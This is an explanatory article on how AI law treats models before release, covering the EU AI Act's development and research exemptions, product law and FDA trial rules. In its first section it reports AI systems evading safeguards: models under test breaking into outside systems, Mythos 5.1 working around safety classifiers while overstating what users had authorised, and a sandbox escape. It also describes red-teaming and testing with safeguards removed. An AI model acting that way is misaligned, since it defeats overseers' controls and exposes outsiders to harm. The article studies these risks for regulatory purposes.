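# AI regulation and unfinished systems: when legal duties begin and what that does to testing before release

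## How a model is built and tested before release

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly apply their main duties to products that a company has sold, released or put to use. The research, training and testing that come first usually fall outside those duties or under lighter ones. For instance, the EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Developers spend months on that earlier work, while the model can already write software and operate computers. In a few cases in 2026, models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. Deciding when the law should begin therefore requires knowing roughly how developers build a model and what they do with it before customers get it.

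### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained network: a very large set of numbers, the weights, with a recipe for turning an input into an output. On its own it does nothing. An AI system is one or more models together with the interface, tools, permissions and safeguards that let people use them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US government bodies, describes agents (systems that take actions towards a goal on their own) in the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).)

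One model can be part of several systems. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. A rule about "the model" would therefore treat the two products as one, while a rule about "the system" would apply to each separately. The system can also change how the model behaves. When Anthropic tested the model on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions that the company places before every conversation there improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

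### The stages of development

Development begins with pre-training. The developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, the network predicts each next fragment, and a program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Engineers measure the total computation in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and lawmakers have adopted the same measure. Pre-training produces a model that continues a text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. The developer's own engineers do most of the testing at this stage. They watch the error fall and try standard question sets on saved copies of the model.

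Post-training turns that model into something useful. Anthropic says this stage aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Much of the work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the better attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is how the company's models learn to reason at length before answering, to try different strategies and to recognise mistakes.

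Many of the practice tasks need tools. A model learning to write code has to run code, and one learning to operate a computer needs a real or simulated computer. By the definitions above, such a model is part of a system well before training ends. It is also already taking actions during training. After a 2026 incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls on training as well as on testing.

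During training, the developer saves snapshots, or checkpoints, of the model. Snapshots from different weeks can behave differently. Developers also keep variants of the model. One common variant is the "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and which developers train to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. Anthropic notes that the results in its system card come from the final snapshots unless it says otherwise. An outside tester who received an earlier snapshot has, strictly speaking, tested a different model from the one customers get.

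The developer then turns the model into a product by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, deciding what it may do without asking, and adding safeguards outside the network. Some safeguards are classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers. Others monitor what an agent does and alert staff. The developer chooses many of these safeguards based on test results, so it cannot fully settle the system before testing. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace rare experts in developing new ones, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

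Staff often start to use the model for real work around this time. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development, when the company is still building the tool and it is not yet operational, and from external deployment to customers or the public. During internal deployment, the system performs tasks and generates value, but only inside the company that made it. It may have fewer safeguards than any customer's version and wider permissions, such as access to private code or the power to launch training runs. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass a set of alignment evaluations (tests of whether it stays within its instructions and authority) before internal use, then restricted that use for a period before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

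Internal use also serves as a test. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and some rarer problems made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A short laboratory test could easily miss behaviour that rare.

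Developers often release a model in stages. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with members of Project Glasswing. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Products can also change after release. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a product name does not identify a fixed set of weights. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's system card appeared, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", a new system of always-on agents that runs on the already released model.

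### Who tests, and for what

Pre-deployment testing covers every evaluation of a model before its release, whoever runs it. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, such as find and exploit software flaws. Alignment evaluations test what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, including whether it ignores limits, deceives its user or claims to have finished work it has not done. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI runs one such test with automated attackers that adjust each attempt based on the model's previous answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed.

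Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gives outside evaluators versions of a model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. One evaluator is METR, a research group that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks. Its test results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. Another outside partner observed Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the event low in severity and reported it.

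Some outside evaluators get more than 20 working days with a model before release, some get less than a week, and others get no access until the model is public. More access improves testing, but it also gives more people the chance to tamper with the weights or steal them.

Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its role, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In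 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The American arrangement is voluntary, which matters, and it looks weak in other ways too. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November found that the centre had no permanent leader, was allocated $10 million a year (about an eighth of the British institute's budget), and had stopped publishing its research. It did co-write the October guidance on incidents, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI help. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but CBS News' *White House framework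 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unreleased.

### Why some tests run without safeguards

A tester who asks a well-guarded model to plan a cyberattack will probably get a refusal. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that request, but very little about whether the model could plan the attack. Testers need to know what the model can do because safeguards fail. Users find wordings that get past them, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's external filters. To learn how bad such a failure would be, the tester has to remove the safeguards first. NIST says developers frequently supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

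Anthropic's July 2026 tests of another model, Claude Opus 5, produced both kinds of result. When asked to help run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. Anthropic could measure the model's capability only by testing the helpful-only version, which fell well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. This method can also reveal worrying capabilities. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. AISI cautions that the results do not describe the model in public use with its safeguards on.

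Developers also have a more routine reason to test models without some protections, which is to learn how well each layer of protection works alone. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. Other tests need the protections in place, including OpenAI's tests of how the model treats users under 18.

In this kind of test, a model may have its full abilities, a set of tools and very little to restrain it, yet the test takes place before release, when the fewest legal duties apply.

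### Triggers, and an invented model

A trigger is the event that makes a legal duty apply. The earliest plausible trigger is the start of training. The developer knows that date exactly but has nothing to test yet. Crossing a compute threshold comes later, and the developer has to calculate when it happens. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models (the most capable general models) uses 10^26. Internal use is harder to date because staff may gradually go from trying a model out to relying on it. Regulators can see when a model is released, but staged releases make the date less clear.

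Unlike the other four, an incident is not scheduled. It also needs a definition. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so compromises the limits or security measures its operator set. The Mythos 5.1 sandbox escape might or might not qualify, depending largely on what counts as "significant".

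A hypothetical model, M, with fixed dates makes the candidates easier to compare. The dates fall in one ordinary year, and the example uses the law as of December 2026. M's developer trains it for 100 days at 2×10^24 operations a day, for a total of 2×10^26 operations.

| Date | What happens to Model M | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Training begins | Start of training |
| 6 February | Training passes 10^25 operations | EU compute threshold |
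| 23 March | Training passes 10^26 operations | California compute threshold |
| 12 May | Training ends at 2×10^26 operations | |
| 1 June | Staff begin to use snapshots for coding | Internal use |
| 15 June | Tests with safeguards off begin | An incident, if one happens |
| 1 July | An outside evaluator receives a snapshot | Release, if supply to a single outsider counts |
| 15 July | 40 firms get a preview | Release, if a limited preview counts |
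| 1 September | General release | Release |
| 1 November | Further training changes the model | Perhaps a second release |

Legal duties can begin months earlier or later depending on which event triggers them. M crosses the EU threshold after five days, with 95% of its training still to come, and the California threshold halfway through training. If duties wait for general release, 212 days pass before they begin. For the last 92 of those days, the developer's staff are using M for real work, and for the last 78, the developer may be running it with its safeguards off. If the July preview counted as the release, duties would begin 48 days earlier, but still a month after the riskiest tests began.

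What the law would regulate changes over the same period. On 6 February, M is a barely trained network. By mid-June it is a family of snapshots, some with tools and some without safeguards. In September it is a product, and from November customers who type the same name get different weights. From which of these dates should the law apply, and should it cover the weights, one snapshot, the system around the weights, or the conduct of the company building it?

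## Why product law waits for the finished product

For most manufactured goods, legal duties under EU law begin on the date of first supply. The AI Act took its central terms, "placing on the market" and "putting into service", from EU law on toys, machinery and lifts. The main official account of those terms is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The Guide is not legally binding but, according to ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), it is key to interpreting the rules.

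### One product, one moment

A company makes a product available on the EU market when it supplies it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of business, whether for money or free. The first such supply is called placing the product on the market. It requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product, but not physical handover. The transfer can be a sale, loan, lease or gift. A product can be placed on the market only after its manufacture is complete, so an order for a machine that the factory has not yet built does not place that machine on the market.

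The rule applies to each unit separately. Suppose a company has sold the same toaster design since 2020 and stricter rules take effect in 2026. The toasters already on the market stay legal, but every one that the company first supplies after the change has to meet the new rules. An AI model that millions of people use over the internet has no separate units, so the rule is harder to apply to AI.

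The European Commission calls placing a product on the market "the most decisive point in time" for applying EU product law. By then the manufacturer must have designed the product to meet the law's essential requirements, assessed its risks and its conformity, compiled a technical file, issued a declaration of conformity and attached the CE mark (the manufacturer's sign that the product complies). Inspectors later check the product against the rules that applied when it was placed on the market. The law therefore affects development, because a manufacturer who skipped the risk assessment cannot lawfully sell the product. But a manufacturer who never supplies the product generally has none of these duties.

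The Commission also lists cases that do not count as placing a product on the market, including goods in the manufacturer's own stock and pre-production units that the maker hands over for testing while manufacture is still going on. Prototypes may appear at trade fairs if they are safe and completely supervised, for example with expert operators and limits on public contact, and if a visible sign warns that they are not yet for sale. Products that a company makes for its own use are also excluded, unless a particular law covers them, as the laws on machinery and civil explosives do. However, the law firm Cooley pointed out in *The New Blue* (2022) that this exclusion appears to conflict with a passage involving employees in the same edition of the Commission's guidance.

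Under some product laws, duties also begin when a product is put into service, meaning its end user first uses it in the EU for its intended purpose. This matters for equipment, such as machinery, that goes straight from manufacture into operation at the client's premises.

These general rules would ignore most of Model M's development. Training supplies nothing to anyone. The staff who code with M from 1 June look like a company using its own product, and the snapshot that goes to an outside evaluator on 1 July looks like a pre-production unit sent for testing. The preview for 40 firms on 15 July is harder. A free loan counts as supply, and the firms may well be doing real work with M, so the answer depends on whether the developer has finished making it. General release on 1 September clearly counts. (The AI Act has its own definitions and exemptions, which could change some of these answers.)

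The framework behind the Guide may change soon. A planned "European product act" groups reviews of it and two other laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In the spring, the European Commission (2026) expected to propose new legislation in the third quarter of the year.

### The case for waiting

The argument for starting the law's duties at supply has four premises:

1. A product harms people only if they are exposed to it.
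2. Exposure begins when the maker supplies the product.
3. Before supply, the maker needs freedom to change the product and test it.
4. Authorities can observe a sale, but they cannot watch a workshop.

Waiting does little harm to safety if premises 1 and 2 are true, and starting earlier would slow the maker down and be hard to enforce if premises 3 and 4 are true. Kwon and Casper find similar assumptions in current AI laws: that development and deployment happen at different times, that risk comes from external use, and that duties begin at market entry. They argue that these assumptions leave gaps in the law when a company uses AI internally for high-stakes work.

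A prototype toaster with a faulty heating element, for example, might burn an engineer, but it cannot burn consumers before it reaches them. Engineers build and discard many versions, and some tests are meant to make the toaster fail, so it would be absurd to require every version to be fit for sale. Once the toaster is in the shops, an inspector can buy one and take it apart. Engineers are an exception because they are exposed to the danger before the toaster is supplied, but few people are in that position, and workplace safety law already protects them.

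AI models also need exposure to do harm. A model that gives terrible answers to test questions on an isolated computer hurts nobody outside. But an agent with a network connection can reach strangers by itself, whereas somebody has to bring a toaster to the people it might burn.

People can be exposed to an AI system's risks before it is supplied, as the 2026 break-ins during testing showed. Theft can also expose them, and the danger isn't limited to one place as it would be with a stolen prototype toaster, because a thief who has a model's weights can run as many copies as the available hardware allows.

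A model can also do useful work before anyone buys it. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more staff adopted them over time. Code that such a model writes can end up in products that outsiders rely on, even though the developer has not supplied the model itself to anyone. A prototype toaster, by contrast, is useful only to the engineers testing it. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers such internal use of a model.

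The need for freedom to test is, if anything, stronger for AI. A law that required every snapshot of a model to meet the standard for release would ban tests with the safeguards off, which reveal the worst dangers. This is a reason to exempt an unfinished product from the standards for finished ones, but not to exempt its testers from any duty to keep it contained. The trade-fair rule already makes this distinction, exempting the prototype from product law for now but requiring the exhibitor to keep it under control.

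Authorities can easily see when an AI model is released, but an inspector who buys a subscription learns much less than one who dismantles a toaster. Development before release is even harder to observe. Kwon and Casper point out that external deployment produces user reports, outside research and press coverage, while internal deployment produces none of these. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so inspectors would have far fewer developers to monitor than they would if they monitored toaster makers.

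How much authorities can see also depends on what the law requires companies to tell them. American regulators know about drug trials because companies have to submit their plans. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear facilities have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. AI development is therefore hard to observe partly because of the rule that this difficulty is supposed to justify.

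### How medicine regulates the experiment

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without approval, and it cannot show that the drug deserves approval without testing it on people. The investigational new drug application, or IND, is the way around this. It allows the company to ship and test an unapproved drug under conditions that appear in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. (The eCFR is the US government's online copy of federal regulations.)

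The company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application containing its plan for the trials, protocols for the specific studies, and supporting evidence such as animal test results. It may begin the trials 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the agency objects. The company also needs approval from an ethics board and, normally, the informed consent of the people taking part. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 no more than several hundred, and phase 3 up to several thousand.

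The company's duties continue while the trials run. It has to report potential serious risks within 15 days, and unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions suspected to be caused by the drug within seven. The FDA can stop a trial by issuing a clinical hold, for instance if the participants face an unreasonable and significant risk. The company may not sell the drug commercially, promote it as safe or effective, or drag out the investigation once it has enough data to apply for approval.

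The rules for medical devices are similar but vary more with risk. One stated purpose of the rules in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* is to preserve "optimum freedom for scientific investigators", as far as public health and ethics allow. If a device could seriously harm a participant, as some implants could, the FDA must approve the study before it begins. For lower-risk devices, the company generally needs approval from an ethics board instead of the FDA. It must also obtain consent, label the device as investigational, monitor the study, keep records and refrain from promotion.

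During a study, the FDA's investigational device exemption lifts most of the ordinary duties, including premarket approval and most manufacturing-quality rules, but the design rules remain where they apply to the device. When the FDA revised its quality rules in the 1990s, it explained that in 1990 Congress had given it power over design before production, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of device recalls. Factory checks come too late to prevent such faults, because a design flaw is already in every unit the factory makes.

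The quality rules in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* also define a finished device as one that is "suitable for use or capable of functioning", whether or not it has been packaged, labelled or sterilised. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote these rules to bring them closer to the international standard. The changes took effect on 2 February 2026, according to rapath's *21 CFR Part 820*, and the definition was still in the rules in July.

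The definition covers more than complete machines. MSOE's teaching notes, *FDA Quality System Regulation Notes*, give the example of dialysis tubing that a company packages and sells separately. People sometimes call it a component, but the FDA regards it as a finished device because it is ready to use. A device can also be finished before it is released. FDA's *Storage, Distribution, and Installation*, part of an older manual, covers manufacturers that need to ship finished devices before the final test data arrive. The critical factor is that the device stays under the manufacturer's control.

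No such rule applies to AI models. If one did, Model M would count as capable of functioning by 1 June at the latest, when staff begin to code with it. The date could arguably be earlier, since snapshots were probably completing practice tasks during training.

Medicine, then, licenses the experiment. The rules cover who may run it, what protects the participants, what the company has to report and when the regulator can stop it. General product law leaves the experiment out, apart from odd cases like the trade fair. (The EU licenses drug trials as well, so this is a difference between fields of law more than between Europe and America.)

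The approach used for drugs would not transfer easily to AI, as M's dates show. If the law treated the tests with safeguards off, which begin on 15 June, as the experiment that needs a licence, and imposed a 30-day wait, the developer would have to file by 16 May, four days after training ends. If staff use counted as the experiment, the deadline would be 2 May, and the developer would have to describe a model that it was still training. Unlike a drug, which remains the same compound throughout the 30 days, M might be several snapshots further on by the end. Proposals to license dangerous AI tests have to address this, perhaps by having regulators approve a type of test and its containment rather than a particular snapshot.

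### Does development expose anyone?

Defenders of the market trigger can argue that most AI development exposes nobody to risk, and the comparison with medicine partly supports them. The eCFR text exempts a drug intended solely for laboratory tests or research animals from the investigational new drug (IND) rules if the company meets certain shipping requirements. Even an extremely poisonous compound can stay outside those rules until it is tested on people.

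By that standard, most AI development is laboratory work and involves nobody outside the company. If the developer had to file an application for every training run and every set of test questions, the filings would delay useful tests, including safety tests, without protecting anyone.

This is a strong argument against starting every duty on the first day of training. It applies to much of M's development, because 120 days pass before staff use M for real work, and many of the tests after that are harmless.

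The case for waiting until the product is finished is much weaker for tests of capable agents. In a drug trial, the company decides when the drug first enters a human body, knows who the participants are, and has normally asked for their consent. An AI test can expose people without anyone deciding to expose them. The developer may believe it is running a laboratory experiment and discover otherwise only when the model gets out of its sandbox. The people affected will not have agreed to take part, and no ethics board could have identified them in advance.

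The reply supports waiting for exposure, or a serious risk of it, rather than for a sale. Product law could use the sale as a stand-in for exposure because the two dates are nearly the same for a product like a toaster, but they can be months apart for an AI model. The AI Act nevertheless kept the date a system goes on the market as the main boundary of its exemption for development.

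## The exemption for research, testing and development

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for unfinished or experimental AI. Article 2(8), the development exemption, covers research, testing and development on a model or system until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6), the scientific research exemption, covers models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, together with their output. Both exemptions are in the Act's article on scope, so work that qualifies for either one carries no duties under the Act.

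### An exempt activity and an exempt object

The development exemption covers development work until the developer supplies the resulting model or system, and it applies to for-profit companies as fully as to universities. The scientific research exemption covers the model or system itself, for as long as scientific research is its only purpose.

| | Development exemption, Article 2(8) | Scientific research exemption, Article 2(6) |
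|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | Research, testing and development work | The model or system, and its output |
| Permitted purpose | Any, including commercial | Scientific research and development only |
| When it ends | On market placement or putting into service | No fixed date |
| How a developer loses it | By supplying the system, or for tests in real-world conditions | By developing or using the system for anything else as well |

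The "sole purpose" test applies twice, to the reason for developing the system and to the reason for putting it into service. A university that uses a commercial transcription program only for research cannot rely on Article 2(6), because the vendor built the program to sell. Recital 25, which the website AI Act Explorer reproduces, points the same way: other AI systems that researchers happen to use in their work stay under the Act. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

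Recital 25 also confirms that product-oriented research falls under the development exemption, and that any resulting system must comply with the Act once its provider supplies it. Article 2(8) therefore only postpones many duties, including some that cover how a system was developed. For example, providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes systems for uses such as hiring and for safety functions in certain products, must develop them on training data that meet set quality criteria. A developer who ignored these criteria during the exempt phase did not breach the Act at the time, but may have to retrain the system before selling it.

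Article 2(8) requires exempt work to follow applicable EU law, which includes data protection and copyright law. National criminal law also applies.

A third provision works through a definition. The Act has special duties for general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Until then, such a model is not a "general-purpose AI model" in the legal sense, however capable it is. Model M on 12 May, with all its 2×10^26 operations of training behind it, could therefore fall outside the category. (When duties on the most capable models begin is a dispute of its own.)

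The exclusion does not make clear whether it covers only models that researchers study or also models they use as tools, for instance to write code for the next model. The wording of Article 3(63) could cover both. But Article 2(8) covers activity "regarding" AI systems or models, which suggests the thing under study, and Recital 25 leaves research tools inside the Act. The narrower reading fits the rest of the Act better. Under the wider one, a company could run its whole research department on an extremely capable model for years without the model ever legally counting as a general-purpose model.

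Article 2(6) is also loosely drafted. It exempts models "put into service" solely for science, but under the Act's definitions a provider can put only systems into service and can only place models on the market. A very literal reading would therefore exempt no models. The legislators named models expressly, so they probably meant "put into service" more broadly, as something like "used".

### Does the development exemption add anything?

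The legal scholar Michèle Finck has asked what the exemption in Article 2(8) is for. The Act's main duties begin only when a system is supplied, so a company still developing one would have none of them even without the exemption.

Article 2(8) may simply be a clarification. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, takes roughly this view. On its reading, work that precedes any deployment, internal or external, falls outside the Act, and Article 2(8) seems to confirm this. Legislators often include provisions to avoid doubt, and a clarification would fit Recital 25's stated aims of supporting innovation and respecting the freedom of science. But courts prefer readings that give each provision some effect, which weakens this interpretation.

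Another answer is that the exemption controls when authorities can act. Many of the requirements for high-risk systems concern how developers build them. Without Article 2(8), an authority might argue that a company intending to sell a hiring tool has to meet the data criteria from the first day of training, and might demand its records. The exemption makes the authority wait until the company supplies the tool. But it makes a difference only if the authority's argument could otherwise have succeeded, which is doubtful because the duties themselves fall on providers who supply systems.

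Some of the Act's duties do not depend on supply. The Act also applies to deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in the course of work. Deployers have to support their staff's understanding of AI, and the Act's list of prohibited practices covers some kinds of use as well as some kinds of sale. A developer testing its own unfinished system is arguably using it.

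The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Among other things, it bans the use of an AI system for the purpose of generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A red team in Paris that wanted to know whether an unreleased image generator would produce such images would have to try to make it produce them, which is the prohibited purpose if the rule is read literally. Article 2(8) exempts the test from the Act as long as the generator is still in development and the test stays in the laboratory.

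After release, the exemption no longer covers tests of the same generator, so the testers would need another defence or the consent of the people in the pictures. For a parallel ban on child sexual abuse material, a recital recognises red-teaming as a legitimate use where national law provides a defence, but no similar passage covers non-consensual images of adults. The exemption therefore does change the result in some cases, including this one, where it protects safety testing before release.

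It is also possible that Article 2(8) exists largely for its final sentence, which keeps real-world testing under the Act. That sentence makes the boundary clear, but the separate articles on real-world testing could have made it clear on their own. The point about use is the most convincing of the four answers, because it identifies a test that is legal under the Act only because of the exemption.

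### Testing in real-world conditions

AI Act Explorer's *Article 60* reproduces the definition of real-world testing: the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, on tests outside them.

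That proviso gives companies a reason to seek approval. A company that tests a high-risk system on real people without approval cannot use the development exemption, because Article 2(8) excludes such tests. Nor does the definition protect it, because the proviso has not been met. An authority could then treat the test as the system's first use for its intended purpose. That would count as putting the system into service, and all the duties for a finished product would apply.

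Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists the conditions. The provider must first submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an express decision. The provider must also have an establishment or a legal representative in the EU and register the test in an EU database. Some sensitive tests, such as those for policing and border control, are registered in a non-public part of the database.

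The people taking part must give informed consent. According to Springlex, a website that republishes EU legislation, they must be told that they can withdraw without penalty and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. The provider must date and document the consent and give them a copy. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm participants, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

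A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and ignore the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. If a serious incident happens, the provider must report it and fix the problem immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The provider remains liable for any damage.

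These rules look much like the American rules for drug trials, including the 30 days. The AI Act therefore licenses some experiments before release, but it selects them by intended use, not by how dangerous the model is. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent does not become one just because it is good at breaking into computer networks. M's developer needs no approval under Article 60 for the tests on 15 June with safeguards off, while a firm that tries out a hiring tool on 200 applicants may need approval, consent forms and a database entry.

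The Act's treatment of public trials is unclear for systems that are not high-risk. If a company lets the public try an unfinished chatbot for a month, the development exemption probably doesn't cover the trial, because it takes place outside the laboratory. The company can't use Article 60 either, because that article is for high-risk systems. Unless the company joins a regulatory sandbox, the trial most likely counts as ordinary supply. The added burden may be small, since the Act requires little of an ordinary chatbot beyond telling people that they are talking to a machine.

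A regulatory sandbox is a voluntary programme in which a company develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. It is unrelated to the sealed computing environment of the same name. The main attractions are official guidance and protection from fines under the Act. The protection applies to companies that keep to the plan and follow the guidance in good faith, but they must still compensate anyone they harm. The programme can include real-world tests, and under Springlex's *Article 76* the authorities running it may relax the time limit on those tests and the condition on protecting vulnerable groups.

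### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus did not change Articles 2(6), 2(8) or 3(63). It allowed more kinds of real-world testing, and those changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

Article 60 originally covered real-world testing only for the high-risk uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas such as recruitment. It now also covers high-risk AI in products under the EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A new Article 60a covers products under Section B, including cars, trains, aircraft and machinery, which the amendment moved there. Each EU country decides whether to allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in Section B products. A country that allows it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it,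 and require a testing plan that the company and the authority agree on.

Article 60a keeps most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limits. It omits the condition that the system's decisions can be reversed and disregarded. This may simply be realistic, since a braking decision can't be reversed after a collision. But the omission removes a protection in a field where mistakes can be fatal. Whether the national frameworks replace it will depend on how countries carry out their general duty to ensure a high level of protection.

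The amendment also seems to have left a gap. The definition of real-world testing still protects only tests that meet the conditions of Article 57 or 60, not those of Article 60a. On a literal reading, an approved test of a self-driving tractor could count as putting the tractor's AI into service. This should matter little in practice, because the Act imposes hardly any direct duties on Section B products.

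The European Union gave national governments another year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one sandbox in operation. It also allowed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to open one. The AI Office's sandbox could take systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, with priority for smaller firms. M's developer could apply to test an assistant built on M there, but the bare weights would be a poor fit because the programme is for systems. Companies that combine a sandbox with real-world testing now need only one plan for both.

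### A hiring tool with its output ignored

Suppose one of the 40 firms in M's preview builds a tool on M to rank job applicants. For three months the firm runs the tool on everyone who applies, without showing recruiters the rankings, and then compares the rankings with the recruiters' own choices. Engineers call this a silent or shadow test. Does it count as laboratory development or real-world testing?

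During laboratory development, the tool arguably affects nobody. It is intended to help the firm choose among applicants, but nobody uses it for that during the test, so the firm treats them exactly as it would have without the tool.

On the other hand, the applicants are real, the tool is doing the job it was built for, and the firm is using its actual recruitment process rather than a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 also requires that people be able to disregard the output of a system under test. This suggests that the legislators expected firms to disregard some outputs during real-world tests and did not think that doing so made a test exempt.

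If the firm ran the tool on last year's applications, on an isolated computer, most lawyers would probably call it development (subject to data protection law). If it copied each day's applications to the same computer overnight, the test would be almost identical, but the applicants would still be waiting for an answer. No obvious principle in the Act separates the two cases. A test that runs live inside the recruitment process is probably real-world testing, while the overnight copy could go either way. If a recruiter even glances at the rankings, either test becomes use.

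If Article 60 does apply, the firm needs a plan, a registration and the applicants' consent. To start on 15 July, it would have to file by 15 June, a month before it receives M. Requiring consent could also bias the results, because the applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse.

The dates create another problem. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, notes that the duties for recruitment systems apply only from 2 December 2027. The amended Act also delays until then the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Someone could therefore argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk yet, and that the testing procedure does not yet bind anyone in this area. If the procedure does already apply, then in December 2026 the firm testing the tool would need approval for a test in which it ignores the rankings, but could put the tool into service and use the rankings to reject people without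 any high-risk duties. A tool launched before the deadline even stays exempt from most of those duties until its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until the deadline, a firm may therefore have more reason to launch early than to test carefully.

### A research model on a public repository

A university group trains a language model to study how such models learn grammar. It publishes a paper and posts the weights online for anyone to download. Both exemptions protect the group until the upload. After that, whether it is still exempt depends on several things.

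Uploading a model ends the development exemption if it places the model on the market. Supplying a model for free can count as placing it on the market, but only in the course of a commercial activity. A university sharing the materials behind a paper has a good argument that the sharing isn't a commercial activity. That argument is much weaker for a company's research laboratory that uploads a model to attract customers to its paid products.

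A research group that builds a model only for science may lose the scientific research exemption when it uploads the model, because it cannot control what others do with it. The exemption still applies if only the group's own purpose counts, but not if releasing the model for any use gives it other purposes. A licence that permits only research would help the group's case, though many researchers prefer licences without such limits because they make the work easier to reuse.

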